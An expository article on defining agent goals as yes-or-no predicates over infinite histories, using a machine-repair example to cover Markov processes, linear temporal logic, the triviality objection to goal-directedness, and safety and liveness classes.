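# Goals as yes-or-no conditions on infinite histories

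## Environments, histories and policies

A predicate goal is a condition that every infinite history of an environment either meets or fails. Examples are "the machine is eventually repaired" and "the machine never breaks". Computer scientists have used such conditions since the 1970s to state what a program must do. Researchers in planning, robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and error) now use them to state what an agent should bring about. The main alternatives assign a number to each whole history or to each step. All of these approaches use the same definition of a history and of its probability.

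### How a history comes about

Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a next state follows, possibly by chance. Then the agent acts again. The record of this is a sequence

s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …

in which s₀ is the starting state, a₀ the first action, s₁ the state that follows it, and so on. A *history* is such a sequence continued without end. A *prefix* is a finite beginning of a history. It stops at a state, because the next move is the agent's. At any given time a prefix is all that anyone has seen.

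Real tasks end, and the usual way to represent them as infinite histories is to add a state that the environment never leaves. A game that ends after forty moves becomes a history that stays in a "game over" state forever. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the alternative, in which a history may end after finitely many steps. Anyone who interprets this ending as the agent's death then has to decide separately what value to give the finite history.

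The standard description of an environment of this kind is a *controlled Markov process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. For every s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 over all next states s′. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a controlled Markov process as a Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, without the reward function and discount factor. The process therefore specifies what can happen and how likely it is, but not which outcomes are desirable.

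*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel, Barreto and colleagues, defines an environment more generally, as any function that takes the whole interaction so far, plus an action, and gives probabilities for what the agent observes next. This includes environments where the next observation depends on events far in the past, and environments that the agent sees only in part.

A small controlled Markov process, the *repair example*, will serve throughout. A machine is in one of three states: Waiting (for repair), Done or Broken. It starts in Waiting, where the agent has three actions, with these probabilities for the next state:

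| Action in Waiting | Waiting | Done | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| rush | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| careful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| idle | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Once the state is Done or Broken, it stays that way whatever the agent does. One possible history is Waiting, careful, Waiting, rush, Done, idle, Done, idle, and so on, with Done and idle repeating forever. One of its prefixes is Waiting, careful, Waiting.

*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives a closely similar example. Its system can attempt a task by a safe procedure or a risky one. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the system back to the start. The risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails completely. That system can leave failure through a reset action, whereas the machine can never leave Broken.

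### Policies

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action after every prefix, or a probability for each action. The notation π(a | h) means the probability that policy π gives to action a after prefix h. A policy is deterministic if it always gives one action probability 1, and memoryless if it depends only on the last state of the prefix.

Always-rush, always-careful and always-idle are deterministic and memoryless. "Careful once, then rush" is deterministic but not memoryless. It gives careful after the prefix Waiting but rush after the longer prefix Waiting, careful, Waiting, even though both prefixes end in the same state. An agent that tosses a fair coin between rush and careful at every step follows a memoryless policy that is not deterministic.

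Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. They define an agent as a rule that maps each finite interaction to probabilities over actions. This includes agents that learn, since what an agent has learned by a given time depends on the interaction up to that time. The definition does not specify the agent's internal mechanism.

Terminology differs between papers. Richens and colleagues call the infinite sequence a trajectory and keep "history" for its prefixes. Forejt and colleagues call both finite and infinite sequences paths, and call a policy an adversary. Other work on verification uses "scheduler" or "strategy" for a policy. The usage above is closest to that of Cifuentes (2026) in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, where a history is infinite and a prefix is a "finite history".

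### From a policy to the probability of a set of histories

An environment model alone does not make any history likely or unlikely, because it leaves the actions open. Add a policy and everything has a probability. The construction begins with prefixes. The probability of a prefix is the product of the probabilities of its steps, as Cifuentes sets it out:

Pr(s₀a₀s₁a₁ … sₙ) = π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₀a₀s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · … · P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

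The factors alternate between the agent's choice and the environment's response. The prefix Waiting, careful, Waiting, careful, Done has probability 1 · 0.9 · 1 · 0.1 = 0.09 under always-careful, 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.0225 under the coin-tossing policy, and 0 under always-rush.

One might hope to go on by giving each infinite history its own probability and adding these up. In general that fails. Suppose the machine is Done and the agent, with nothing left to do, tosses a coin at every step between idle and careful. Any particular endless run of tosses has a probability below ½, below ¼, below ⅛ and so on, hence 0. Yet one of these runs will certainly occur. (Cifuentes does write the probability of a goal as a sum over single histories, but this is shorthand for the construction that follows.)

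The solution is to assign probabilities to sets of histories. The set of all histories that begin with a given prefix is called a *cylinder set*, and its probability is the probability of the prefix. These probabilities are consistent with one another. For example, the histories that begin with Waiting, careful, Waiting divide into smaller sets according to the next action and state, and the probabilities of the smaller sets add up to that of the larger one.

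Other sets then get their probabilities from the cylinder sets. If a set is made up of a finite or infinite list of cylinder sets that do not overlap, its probability is the sum of theirs. The histories outside a set have probability 1 minus that of the set. *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) uses Carathéodory's extension theorem to extend these probabilities, in the only consistent way, to every set that can be built by repeating such steps. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to get the same result, that for each policy and each distribution over starting states, exactly one probability measure on infinite histories agrees with the step-by-step probabilities.

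Some sets of histories are so irregular that they have no probability. Forejt and colleagues mention this only once, because their tutorial uses no such sets. This doesn't affect the repair example either.

### The probability of ever reaching Done

Each history in which the machine is Done at some time has exactly one prefix that ends at the first appearance of Done. The set of these histories is therefore a union of non-overlapping cylinder sets, one for each such prefix, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

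Under always-rush only one of these prefixes has a positive probability, namely Waiting, rush, Done. The answer is 0.8.

Under always-careful there is one for each number of attempts. Done arrives at attempt n if the first n − 1 attempts leave the machine in Waiting and the next one succeeds, which has probability 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ · 0.1. The sum is

0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.

Under always-idle no such prefix has a positive probability, and the answer is 0.

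Always-careful reaches Done with probability 1, but the environment model still allows a history in which every attempt leaves the machine in Waiting. The probability of that history is less than 0.9ⁿ for every n, so it is 0. Probabilists say that the machine reaches Done *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1 but not in every possible history. Baier and colleagues give the example of a protocol that resends a message until it arrives, where each try succeeds with probability 0.9. The message arrives with probability 1, although there is one infinite computation in which every try fails. The protocol has a 0.999 chance of delivering the message within three tries, while always-careful has only a 0.271 chance of reaching Done within three attempts and needs 22 attempts to pass 0.9.

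Solving an equation is often a faster way to find these probabilities than adding up a sum. Let x be the probability of ever reaching Done from Waiting. Under always-careful, one step leads either to Done, with probability 0.1, or back to Waiting, where the probability of reaching Done is again x. So x = 0.1 + 0.9x, which gives x = 1. For the coin-tossing policy, the equation is x = 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · (0.1 + 0.9x), which gives x = 9/11, or about 0.82. For "careful once, then rush", the probability can be calculated directly as 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.82 exactly.

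The method can go wrong, as it does for always-idle, where the equation is x = x and every number solves it. Pranger (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, teaches the remedy, which is to check first which states lead where. States that cannot reach the target get the value 0, states that are certain to reach it get 1, and only the rest go into the equations. Under always-idle, Waiting cannot lead to Done, so x = 0.

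### Expected utility and discounted reward

A *utility function* assigns a real number to every history. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by each history's probability under the policy and the environment model. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) uses the same scheme with a utility function on infinite sequences of the agent's perceptions.

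Suppose a history has utility 10 if the machine ends up Done, −5 if it ends up Broken, and 0 if it waits forever. Always-rush then has an expected utility of 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 5 = 7, always-careful has 10, and always-idle has 0.

The average can be infinite or undefined. Let a history be worth 2ⁿ when the repair succeeds at attempt n. Under the always-careful policy, the terms of the average are 0.1 · 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ · 2ⁿ, which grow with n, so their sum is infinite. For an agent with an unbounded utility function whose hypotheses about the world include all computable functions, de Blanc proved that the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The proof needs some further assumptions, which he considers plausible with perhaps one exception.

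A *reward* is a number that comes at each step. To get one figure for a whole history one has to combine the rewards, and the most common way is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Later rewards count for less. In reinforcement learning, as Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *DeepLTL*, state the standard problem, the aim is a policy with the highest expected value of this sum. Suppose the repair example pays a reward of 1 on the step that brings the machine to Done and 0 on all others, with γ = 0.9. A history in which the third attempt succeeds has the rewards 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … and a discounted sum of 0.81.

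Discounting also keeps the total finite as long as the rewards are bounded. If the machine gave a reward of 1 for every step it spent in Done, the plain sum would grow without limit, while the discounted sum could never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. A discounted sum assigns one number to each history, so it is a utility function. Wyeth and Hutter start from this case and then replace the discounted sum with other utility functions.

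### Next, eventually, always, until

The most widely used language for stating conditions on histories precisely is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Its formulas combine simple facts about a single step, such as "the machine is Done" or "the agent rushes", using "and", "or", "not" and four operators that specify when the facts hold. A formula is true or false at each step of a history, and the history satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first step.

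- *Next* φ is true if φ is true one step later. "Next Done" holds when the very first action repairs the machine.
- *Eventually* φ is true if φ is true now or at some later step. "Eventually Done" holds when the repair succeeds at any time at all.
- *Always* φ is true if φ is true now and at every later step. "Always not Broken" holds when the machine never breaks.
- φ *until* ψ is true if ψ is true now or at some later step and φ is true at every step before that. "No rushing until Done" holds when the repair succeeds and the agent has not rushed on the way there. It fails in a history of endless idling, because Done has to come.

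Jackermeier and Abate take "next" and "until" as basic and define "eventually" and "always" from them. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ".

Operators can also be nested. For a robot on a floor with coloured zones, "eventually always green" means that the robot reaches a green zone at some point and stays in green from then on, while "always eventually blue" means that it keeps returning to blue forever. In the repair example, "eventually always Done" adds nothing to "eventually Done", because Done is permanent. If the machine could fail again after a repair, a history could satisfy "eventually Done" but not "eventually always Done".

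Every LTL formula picks out a set of histories that has a probability, so each policy satisfies each formula with some definite probability. For the repair example these are:

| Formula | Always-rush | Always-careful | Always-idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| next Done | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| eventually Done | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| always not Broken | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| no rushing until Done | 0 | 1 | 0 |

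## A goal as a predicate and a model

An LTL formula such as "eventually Done" is true of some histories and false of the others. A goal has two parts. The first can be any function that divides histories in this way, whether or not a formula can express it. The second is an environment model, which can be used to calculate how likely the wanted histories are under each policy.

### The definition

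Take a set of states and a set of actions, and let H be the set of all infinite sequences s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … that use them. A *predicate* is a function

G : H → {true, false}

and a *predicate goal* is a pair (G, P), in which G is a predicate and P is an environment model with a starting state. For each policy π the pair has a *success probability*. This is the probability, when an agent follows π in P, of the set of histories for which G is true. (G must therefore pick out a set that has a probability.)

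H includes sequences that the environment can never produce. In the repair example, a machine cannot recover from Broken, so the model gives probability 0 to any sequence that begins Waiting, rush, Broken, careful, Done. Such a sequence still belongs to H, and "eventually Done" is true of it. Because H includes these sequences, one can write the predicate before knowing anything about the environment and keep it unchanged if the model turns out to be wrong.

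The predicate and the model are each of little use alone. An agent that has the predicate "eventually Done" but no model has no reason to prefer careful to rush, since the effects of the two actions might be swapped in another workshop. The model alone does not determine which results are good. Under the same model, an owner who wants the machine repaired should choose always-careful, while an owner who wants it broken should choose always-rush, which reaches Broken with probability 0.2, the highest of any policy.

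Here are three repair goals in this form, with their success probabilities under four of the policies from the previous section:

| Predicate | True when | Always-rush | Careful once, then rush | Always-careful | Always-idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eventually Done | sₜ = Done for some t | 0.8 | 0.82 | 1 | 0 |
| always not Broken | sₜ ≠ Broken for every t | 0.8 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| eventually Done and always not Broken | both conditions hold | 0.8 | 0.82 | 1 | 0 |

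Computer scientists call "eventually Done" a reachability condition and "always not Broken" a safety condition.

"Eventually Done" has the same success probability as the combined goal under every policy, not just these four, because in this model a machine that reaches Done has never been Broken. The two predicates are still different functions, because their values differ on sequences that pass through Broken on the way to Done. Suppose that careful could also rescue a broken machine, with probability 0.1 at each attempt. Then an agent that rushed once and was careful from then on would reach Done with probability 1 but achieve the combined goal with probability only 0.8.

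### From programs to agents

Some programs, such as operating systems, are meant to run forever, so they have no final output to check. Pnueli's formulas specify how such programs should behave. A program is correct if all its runs satisfy its formula, and the program itself doesn't have to refer to the formula.

Planning researchers took up the same idea. A classical planner receives a starting state, a description of what each action does, and a set of goal states, and it searches for a sequence of actions that leads to one of those goal states. In the 1990s Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza extended this to "temporally extended goals", which are temporal-logic conditions on the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. Such a planner has both a predicate, which is the temporal-logic condition, and an environment model, which is the description of the actions.

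In agent programming, where people write software agents in terms of beliefs, goals and plans, several types of goal had grown up separately. There were goals to achieve something, to maintain something, to perform an action and to find something out. As van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, pointed out, each of these describes a set of computations that the agent wants to realise, and LTL can express them all:

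- An achievement goal for φ is "eventually φ".
- A maintenance goal for φ is "always φ". A *reactive* maintenance goal, where the agent waits for things to go wrong and then fixes them, is "always, if not φ, then eventually φ".
- A perform goal is "eventually the agent has done a".
- A query goal is "eventually the agent believes φ or believes not φ". (Taken literally, a false belief would also satisfy this.)

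They concluded that any property of computations can in principle be a goal, but they doubted that one could equip an agent to pursue every such property effectively.

Unlike the pair (G, P), the definition by van Riemsdijk and colleagues also makes a goal a mental attitude, one that concerns courses of events the agent "has chosen to put effort into bringing about". This separates a goal from a specification in Pnueli's sense. They allow that a programmer could write an agent as a fixed set of plans that happen to bring about the right results, but the goal then only describes the desired behaviour. An agent with an explicit goal can make a new plan when the old one fails, and it can suspend or drop the goal.

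Three years later, the same researchers put the formulas themselves into the agent's program in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011). Their example is a personal assistant that has to book a meeting and then keep the participants free until it takes place. A plain achievement goal would count as fulfilled once the meeting was in everyone's diary, even if someone cancelled the next day. The better formula is "eventually, the meeting is scheduled and the participants are available until it occurs". The assistant also has the goal "no travel booking until the budget is approved", which, like "no rushing until Done", fails if the budget is never approved.

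Dastani and colleagues translate each formula into simpler goals to achieve or maintain something, which existing agent languages can handle. Instead of using a model of the environment, they assume that once an agent adopts a goal to achieve φ, it will eventually come to believe φ. In the repair example, an agent that plans to rush would violate this assumption one time in five. They also list properties that a goal should have, including that the agent drops it when it becomes impossible. An agent that wants "eventually Done" should therefore give up once the machine is Broken, but it needs a model to know that Done has become impossible.

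### Goal states, preferences and goal-models

A predicate goal differs from a *goal state*, though the two are easy to confuse. Calling Done the goal state leaves open whether the machine has to reach Done once, stay there from some point on, or be there at a deadline, and each of these is a different predicate. A set of goal states also cannot express "no rushing until Done", because a history with rushing and a history without it can both reach Done. Adding a record of past rushing to the state solves this by splitting Done into two states.

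Decision theory usually starts from a *preference relation over lotteries*, which ranks probability distributions over outcomes. A predicate goal needs an added rule to rank them. The usual rule is that a higher success probability is better, but another rule could require only a success probability of at least 0.95 and be indifferent above that. Even with the usual rule, a single predicate cannot represent some preferences. If someone likes Done best, endless waiting less and Broken least, the predicate must treat two of these outcomes as equal because it has only two values.

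Richard Ngo proposes a more radical departure from utility functions in *On Goal-Models* (February 2026). A goal-model is the same type of thing as an agent's model of the world, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they score every possible world, usually by a few simple features, whereas goal-models are "local but deep". For example, an architect with a cathedral in mind has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but may have no meaningful way to score other cathedrals or to choose between gambles over them. The architect keeps making whatever changes seem to bring the building closer to the ideal. Ngo describes the idea as inchoate, and it has no formal definition yet.

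By this classification a predicate is global, because it is true or false of every history in H, including very strange ones. Whether it is shallow depends on what "the predicate" means. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* draws on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression picks out and how it does so. "Always not Broken" and "not eventually Broken" are different formulas, but they pick out the same histories and so define the same function G. The commenter likens utility functions to what is picked out, and goal-models to how it is picked out. An agent that learns that "Broken" covers two different faults needs to know why it was avoiding Broken, and G does not contain this information.

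Another comment on the post describes an agent that works without utilities or rewards. It takes a model trained to predict recorded play, conditions it on the player winning, and samples an action from the resulting predictions. Such an agent does not reliably choose the action most likely to lead to the goal, as the repair example shows. Suppose the records come from the agent that tosses a coin between rush and careful. Given that the machine ends up Done, the probability that the first action was rush is 22/45, or about 0.49. Careful is only slightly more likely because the model predicts that the coin-tossing will continue afterwards. An agent that samples this way at every step reaches Done with probability 0.819, compared with 0.818 for the coin-tosser it learned from and 1 for always-careful. An agent with the predicate goal ("eventually Done", P) would compare policies by their success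 probability and choose always-careful.

### The triviality objection

The definition allows any function from histories to true or false to count as a goal. This is so broad that the claim "this agent has a goal" seems empty.

1. For any policy π, let Gπ be the predicate "π could have produced this history". It is true of a history when π gives positive probability to every action in it.
2. An agent that follows π satisfies Gπ with probability 1, whatever the environment model. At each step the probability of an action that π rules out is 0, and infinitely many zeros still add up to 0.
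3. So every policy achieves some predicate goal perfectly.
4. Some policies are not directed at a goal in any ordinary sense.
5. So from the fact that an agent perfectly achieves some predicate goal, it does not follow that the agent is goal-directed. Nor does anything else follow about what it will do.

For always-idle, Gπ is "the agent idles at every step". For the coin-tosser, it is "the agent never idles". Always-rush also satisfies this predicate, but the argument needs only that the coin-tosser does. An agent that picks among all three actions at random satisfies "the agent idles infinitely often" with probability 1, and this predicate excludes some policies. The agent therefore has a goal that excludes some policies even if one disqualifies its Gπ for being true of every history.

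Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made an argument of the same form about utility functions in December 2018. Given any policy, define a utility function that assigns 1 to each step where the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 to each step where it does not. The policy then maximises that utility function. Shah was disputing the claim that *coherence arguments* show that very capable AI systems will pursue goals. These arguments hold that an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility will make choices that leave it worse off for certain. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies the point to a single observed history, which is always consistent with coherence because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. A reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal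 directed*, reduces his argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

A few weeks before Shah's construction appeared, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) published a similar one, based on a yes-or-no condition, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Unlike Shah, they wanted to show that a suitable reward function exists for any behaviour a user might intend. They define H* as the set of acceptable histories and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H*. They state that if H* is not empty, an optimal policy for some such reward stays in H* with probability 1. This is too strong when the environment involves chance. For example, if H* is the set of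 histories in which the first action repairs the machine, it is not empty, but no policy stays in it with probability above 0.8, so no reward function can produce a policy that stays in it with probability 1. Their claim holds if some policy stays in H* with probability 1, which depends on the environment model as well as on H*.

The triviality objection is valid, but it applies only to the claim that an agent has *some* goal. In the repair example, the claim that an agent maximises the probability of "eventually Done" rules out always-idle, always-rush and every other policy that reaches Done with probability below 1. The general claim has content only if we specify which predicates, or which predicate-model pairs, count as goals.

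### Restricting what counts as a goal

One restriction is to admit only predicates about the states of the environment, which excludes "the agent idles at every step". In the repair example, however, this restriction excludes very little, because every deterministic policy still satisfies, with probability 1, an ordinary condition on states that some other policy fails. A policy that never rushes while the machine is Waiting satisfies "always not Broken", and one that rushes at attempt n satisfies "the machine leaves Waiting by attempt n". The always-idle policy also satisfies a natural condition on states, "always Waiting".

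The restriction rules out more behavior in environments where the agent can change the probabilities of outcomes but can't make any outcome certain. For example, an agent might choose once between three repairs that succeed with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and otherwise break the machine. An agent that wants Done takes the 0.9 repair, and one that wants Broken takes the 0.3 repair. No predicate on the resulting state makes the 0.6 repair the best choice, except those that make all three choices equally good. So an agent that chooses it has no goal of the permitted kind here.

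This rules out goals about actions, which people do have, such as the perform goals of agent programming. It also no longer excludes Gπ if the state records which action the agent has just performed, as it does in the work of Dastani and colleagues, because Gπ is then a predicate on states again.

Triviality can also come from the model. If P is whatever the agent believes about its environment, any policy can be ideal for "always not Broken", as long as the agent believes that every departure from that policy would break the machine. For example, always-idle is ideal for an agent that believes the machine will break at the first touch. So a restriction on predicates must be paired with either a restriction on models or a model fixed by someone other than the agent.

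Another reply is to require success in many environments. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out its moves from the rules by searching ahead, and the other looks them up in a table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the lookup program loses to anyone half competent. Describing a program as "trying to win" therefore predicts how the searching program will behave in a new situation, but not how the lookup program will. An agent in the repair example could face the same test. If rush and careful swap effects, an agent that consults the new model switches to rush and still reaches Done with probability 1, while always-careful drops to 0.8.

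This is good evidence about "eventually Done", but it does not defeat the objection by itself. By premise 2, a policy satisfies its own Gπ in every environment, so the table always satisfies the goal of following the table. Shah writes that one could say the table is trying to act according to its policy, but that this goal is so weird and complicated that perhaps it should not count. He adds that he does not know how to draw the line in theory. The difficulty disappears if a tester chooses a list of goals and the agent has to do well at each of them on request, since Gπ is not on the list. But such a test measures what an agent can do when asked, not what it pursues when left alone.

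A related idea is to give more weight to success that few policies achieve. Many policies make the machine leave Waiting, but far fewer reach Done with probability 1, so reaching Done is stronger evidence of a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, turns this idea into a numerical measure. In one experiment, an agent moves on a grid towards a goal region, and the researchers increased the region's length from one square to four. The score for the environment's own reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to hit. When the method could search for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the same few squares, so a utility function that rewarded only the nearer ones explained its behaviour better than the true reward did. The idea is sensible up to a point, but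 when π is deterministic, hardly any other policy satisfies Gπ, so a search over all predicates would select Gπ, the predicate we wanted to rule out.

That leaves a penalty on complicated goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description of a system. A *device* description gives the system's response to each input. An *agent* description names something the system is optimising and derives the responses from that, allowing for occasional mistakes. Each kind starts with probability ½, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities as the system moves. In the experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions let it react to the cell in front of it and to its own last move, while the agent descriptions allow four goals, one for each balloon. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms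 of the probability that each kind of description gives to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| to the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

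The straight path to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by odds of more than 900 to 1. Even the long detour to the blue balloon counts as goal-directed, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a clumsy pursuer is still the better explanation. These verdicts agree well with common sense, but they depend heavily on the list of goals. Running in circles is classed as device-like partly because "run in circles" is not one of the four permitted goals. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the agent description scored 92.14 and lost to the device description, which scored 64.49 (lower is better). When the researchers allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent description's score fell to 30.30.

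One could replace the short list with all computable goals and give each a prior probability that shrinks with the length of its description. Orseau and colleagues find that length alone then cannot permanently separate agents from devices, because "Find the best policy for this goal and follow it" is itself a short program that maps inputs to outputs. Adding this program turns any agent description into a device description that is longer by only a fixed amount. They therefore propose penalizing devices for computing time as well. This gives agents an unfair advantage, since their planning time isn't penalized, so the researchers suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal, which seems ad hoc. They conclude that every physical system can be described as either an agent or a device, and that which description is better depends partly on the observer's prior knowledge. A thermostat,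 for example, is about equally easy to describe either way.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed a definition that compares the complexity of the goal with the complexity of the behaviour it calls for. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

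C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

C measures complexity and can include computing time and memory as well as program length. The D term measures how far the beliefs are from a standard starting point ζ₀ that favours simple environments. For a predicate goal, U is 1 on histories that satisfy G and 0 on the rest. The inequality then requires that anything that performs as well as π be more complex than the predicate and the beliefs together, by at least g. "Win at chess" is a short condition, but every program that wins against strong opponents is long or slow, so g can be large. Gπ fails the test because it is about as complex as π. The belief that any departure from π leads to disaster also fails because it contains a description of π. This test is therefore the only one of these replies that blocks triviality in both the goal and the beliefs.

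The definition is also strict. Always-careful is the ideal policy for "eventually Done", but it is at least as simple as the goal, so it scores about as low as always-idle. The definition measures how much competence a goal requires, which is not quite the same as whether an agent has the goal. A simple penalty on length has the opposite weakness, since it barely penalizes "the agent idles at every step", which is about as short as a predicate can be.

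### Reading a goal off an agent

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such repair can make goal-directedness an objective property. They start with MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which treats an agent as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that its actions can be predicted by assuming it optimises that function. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. If the cheese is replaced with an inescapable black hole, every path leads into it. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the measure may handle such cases, because it rules that nothing can be goal-directed towards what it cannot affect, but they think this depends on how one formalises "affect".

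These cases are fairly harmless for predicate goals, because one can calculate from the predicate and the model when the agent's behaviour stops being evidence either way. Once the machine is Broken, every policy reaches Done with probability 0, and once it is Done, every policy has already succeeded.

Their problem of *granularity*, how to tell a goal with n conditions from the same goal with one more, is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or just an end to its hunger. In the repair example, "eventually Done" and "eventually Done and always not Broken" have the same success probability under every policy, so watching the agent in that environment cannot show which of them it pursues. An environment in which broken machines can recover would separate these two, but other pairs would remain, such as "eventually Done" and "eventually Done, unless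 it snows" in a workshop where it never snows. A finite set of tests always leaves some predicates that agree on everything tested. Simplicity can break the tie, but the result then depends partly on how we measure simplicity.

This is a difficulty for an observer who has only an agent's behaviour to go on, but not for a designer who writes the predicate down and builds one to pursue it. It would help to look inside the agent for a representation of the goal that the agent uses to make decisions, as van Riemsdijk and colleagues' definition suggests. An agent that merely follows π need not represent Gπ. The check is easy for Dastani and colleagues' agents because the formula is in the program.

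Rajcic and Søgaard are pessimistic about finding goals inside trained neural networks. They argue that the same goal can take different forms in different systems, and that part of it may lie outside the system, as when a mouse that is after cheese is aware only of looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance, which they take as a sign that goals are not directly encoded in the weights. But the networks were simple and linear, the tasks were artificial sorting problems, and the classifiers were given only raw weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger networks or about methods that examine a network while it is running.

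## Which predicates can be checked, and when

Anyone checking whether an agent has achieved its goal can examine only a prefix of the history. For some predicates, that can be enough. Once the machine is Done, "eventually Done" is true whatever happens next, and once it is Broken, "always not Broken" is permanently false. For other predicates, no prefix is long enough to give an answer.

### What a prefix can settle

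A prefix *confirms* a predicate if every history that begins with that prefix satisfies the predicate. It *refutes* the predicate if no such history does. Both definitions range over every history in H, including impossible ones.

- A predicate is a *safety* predicate if each history that fails it has a prefix that refutes it. "Always not Broken" is an example.
- A predicate is a *guarantee* predicate if each history that satisfies it has a prefix that confirms it. Reachability predicates such as "eventually Done" belong here, and so does "no rushing until Done", although merely reaching Done does not satisfy it.
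- A predicate is a *liveness* predicate if no prefix refutes it. "Eventually Done" is a liveness predicate as well as a guarantee predicate, because in H Done can follow any prefix.
- A *recurrence* predicate requires something to happen infinitely often, as in "the agent idles infinitely often". LTL expresses this with "always eventually". The negation, "from some point on the agent never idles", is a *persistence* predicate.

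Leslie Lamport introduced safety and liveness in 1977. He described safety informally as a bad thing never happening, and liveness as a good thing eventually happening. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave liveness the exact definition above. They also tried stricter definitions, but one excluded "every request for service eventually succeeds", which they thought any definition of liveness should cover.

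The other classes come from *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990), which defines all but liveness by first choosing a set of good prefixes. A safety predicate requires all prefixes of a history to be good, a guarantee predicate at least one, a recurrence predicate infinitely many, and a persistence predicate all but finitely many. For the recurrence predicate "the agent idles infinitely often", a prefix is good if its last action is idle. Every safety or guarantee predicate is also a recurrence predicate. For instance, a history that reaches Done has infinitely many prefixes that contain Done.

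| Predicate | If true, does a prefix confirm it? | If false, does a prefix refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| next Done | always | always |
| always not Broken | never | always |
| eventually Done | always | never |
| no rushing until Done | always | only if the agent rushes before Done |
| eventually Done and always not Broken | never | only if the machine breaks |
| the agent idles infinitely often | never | never |

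The combined repair goal, in the fifth row, is not a safety, guarantee or liveness predicate. No prefix confirms the goal, because a machine that is Done might still break in some sequence in H. A machine that waits forever fails the goal, but no prefix shows the failure.

The last row describes many practical requirements. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the standard example, "every request is eventually acknowledged". Any prefix could be followed by endless acknowledgements, which would satisfy the requirement, or by endless requests without acknowledgement, which would violate it, so a program that monitors the system can never report either result. Reactive maintenance goals in agent programming, which have the form "always, if not φ, then eventually φ", have the same problem because they are true of exactly the histories in which φ holds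 infinitely often.

Most requirements are easier to monitor than this. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, can sort 55 formula patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998 by the narrowest class that contains each. Of these patterns, 37 are safety predicates, 12 are recurrence predicates, and one is a guarantee predicate.

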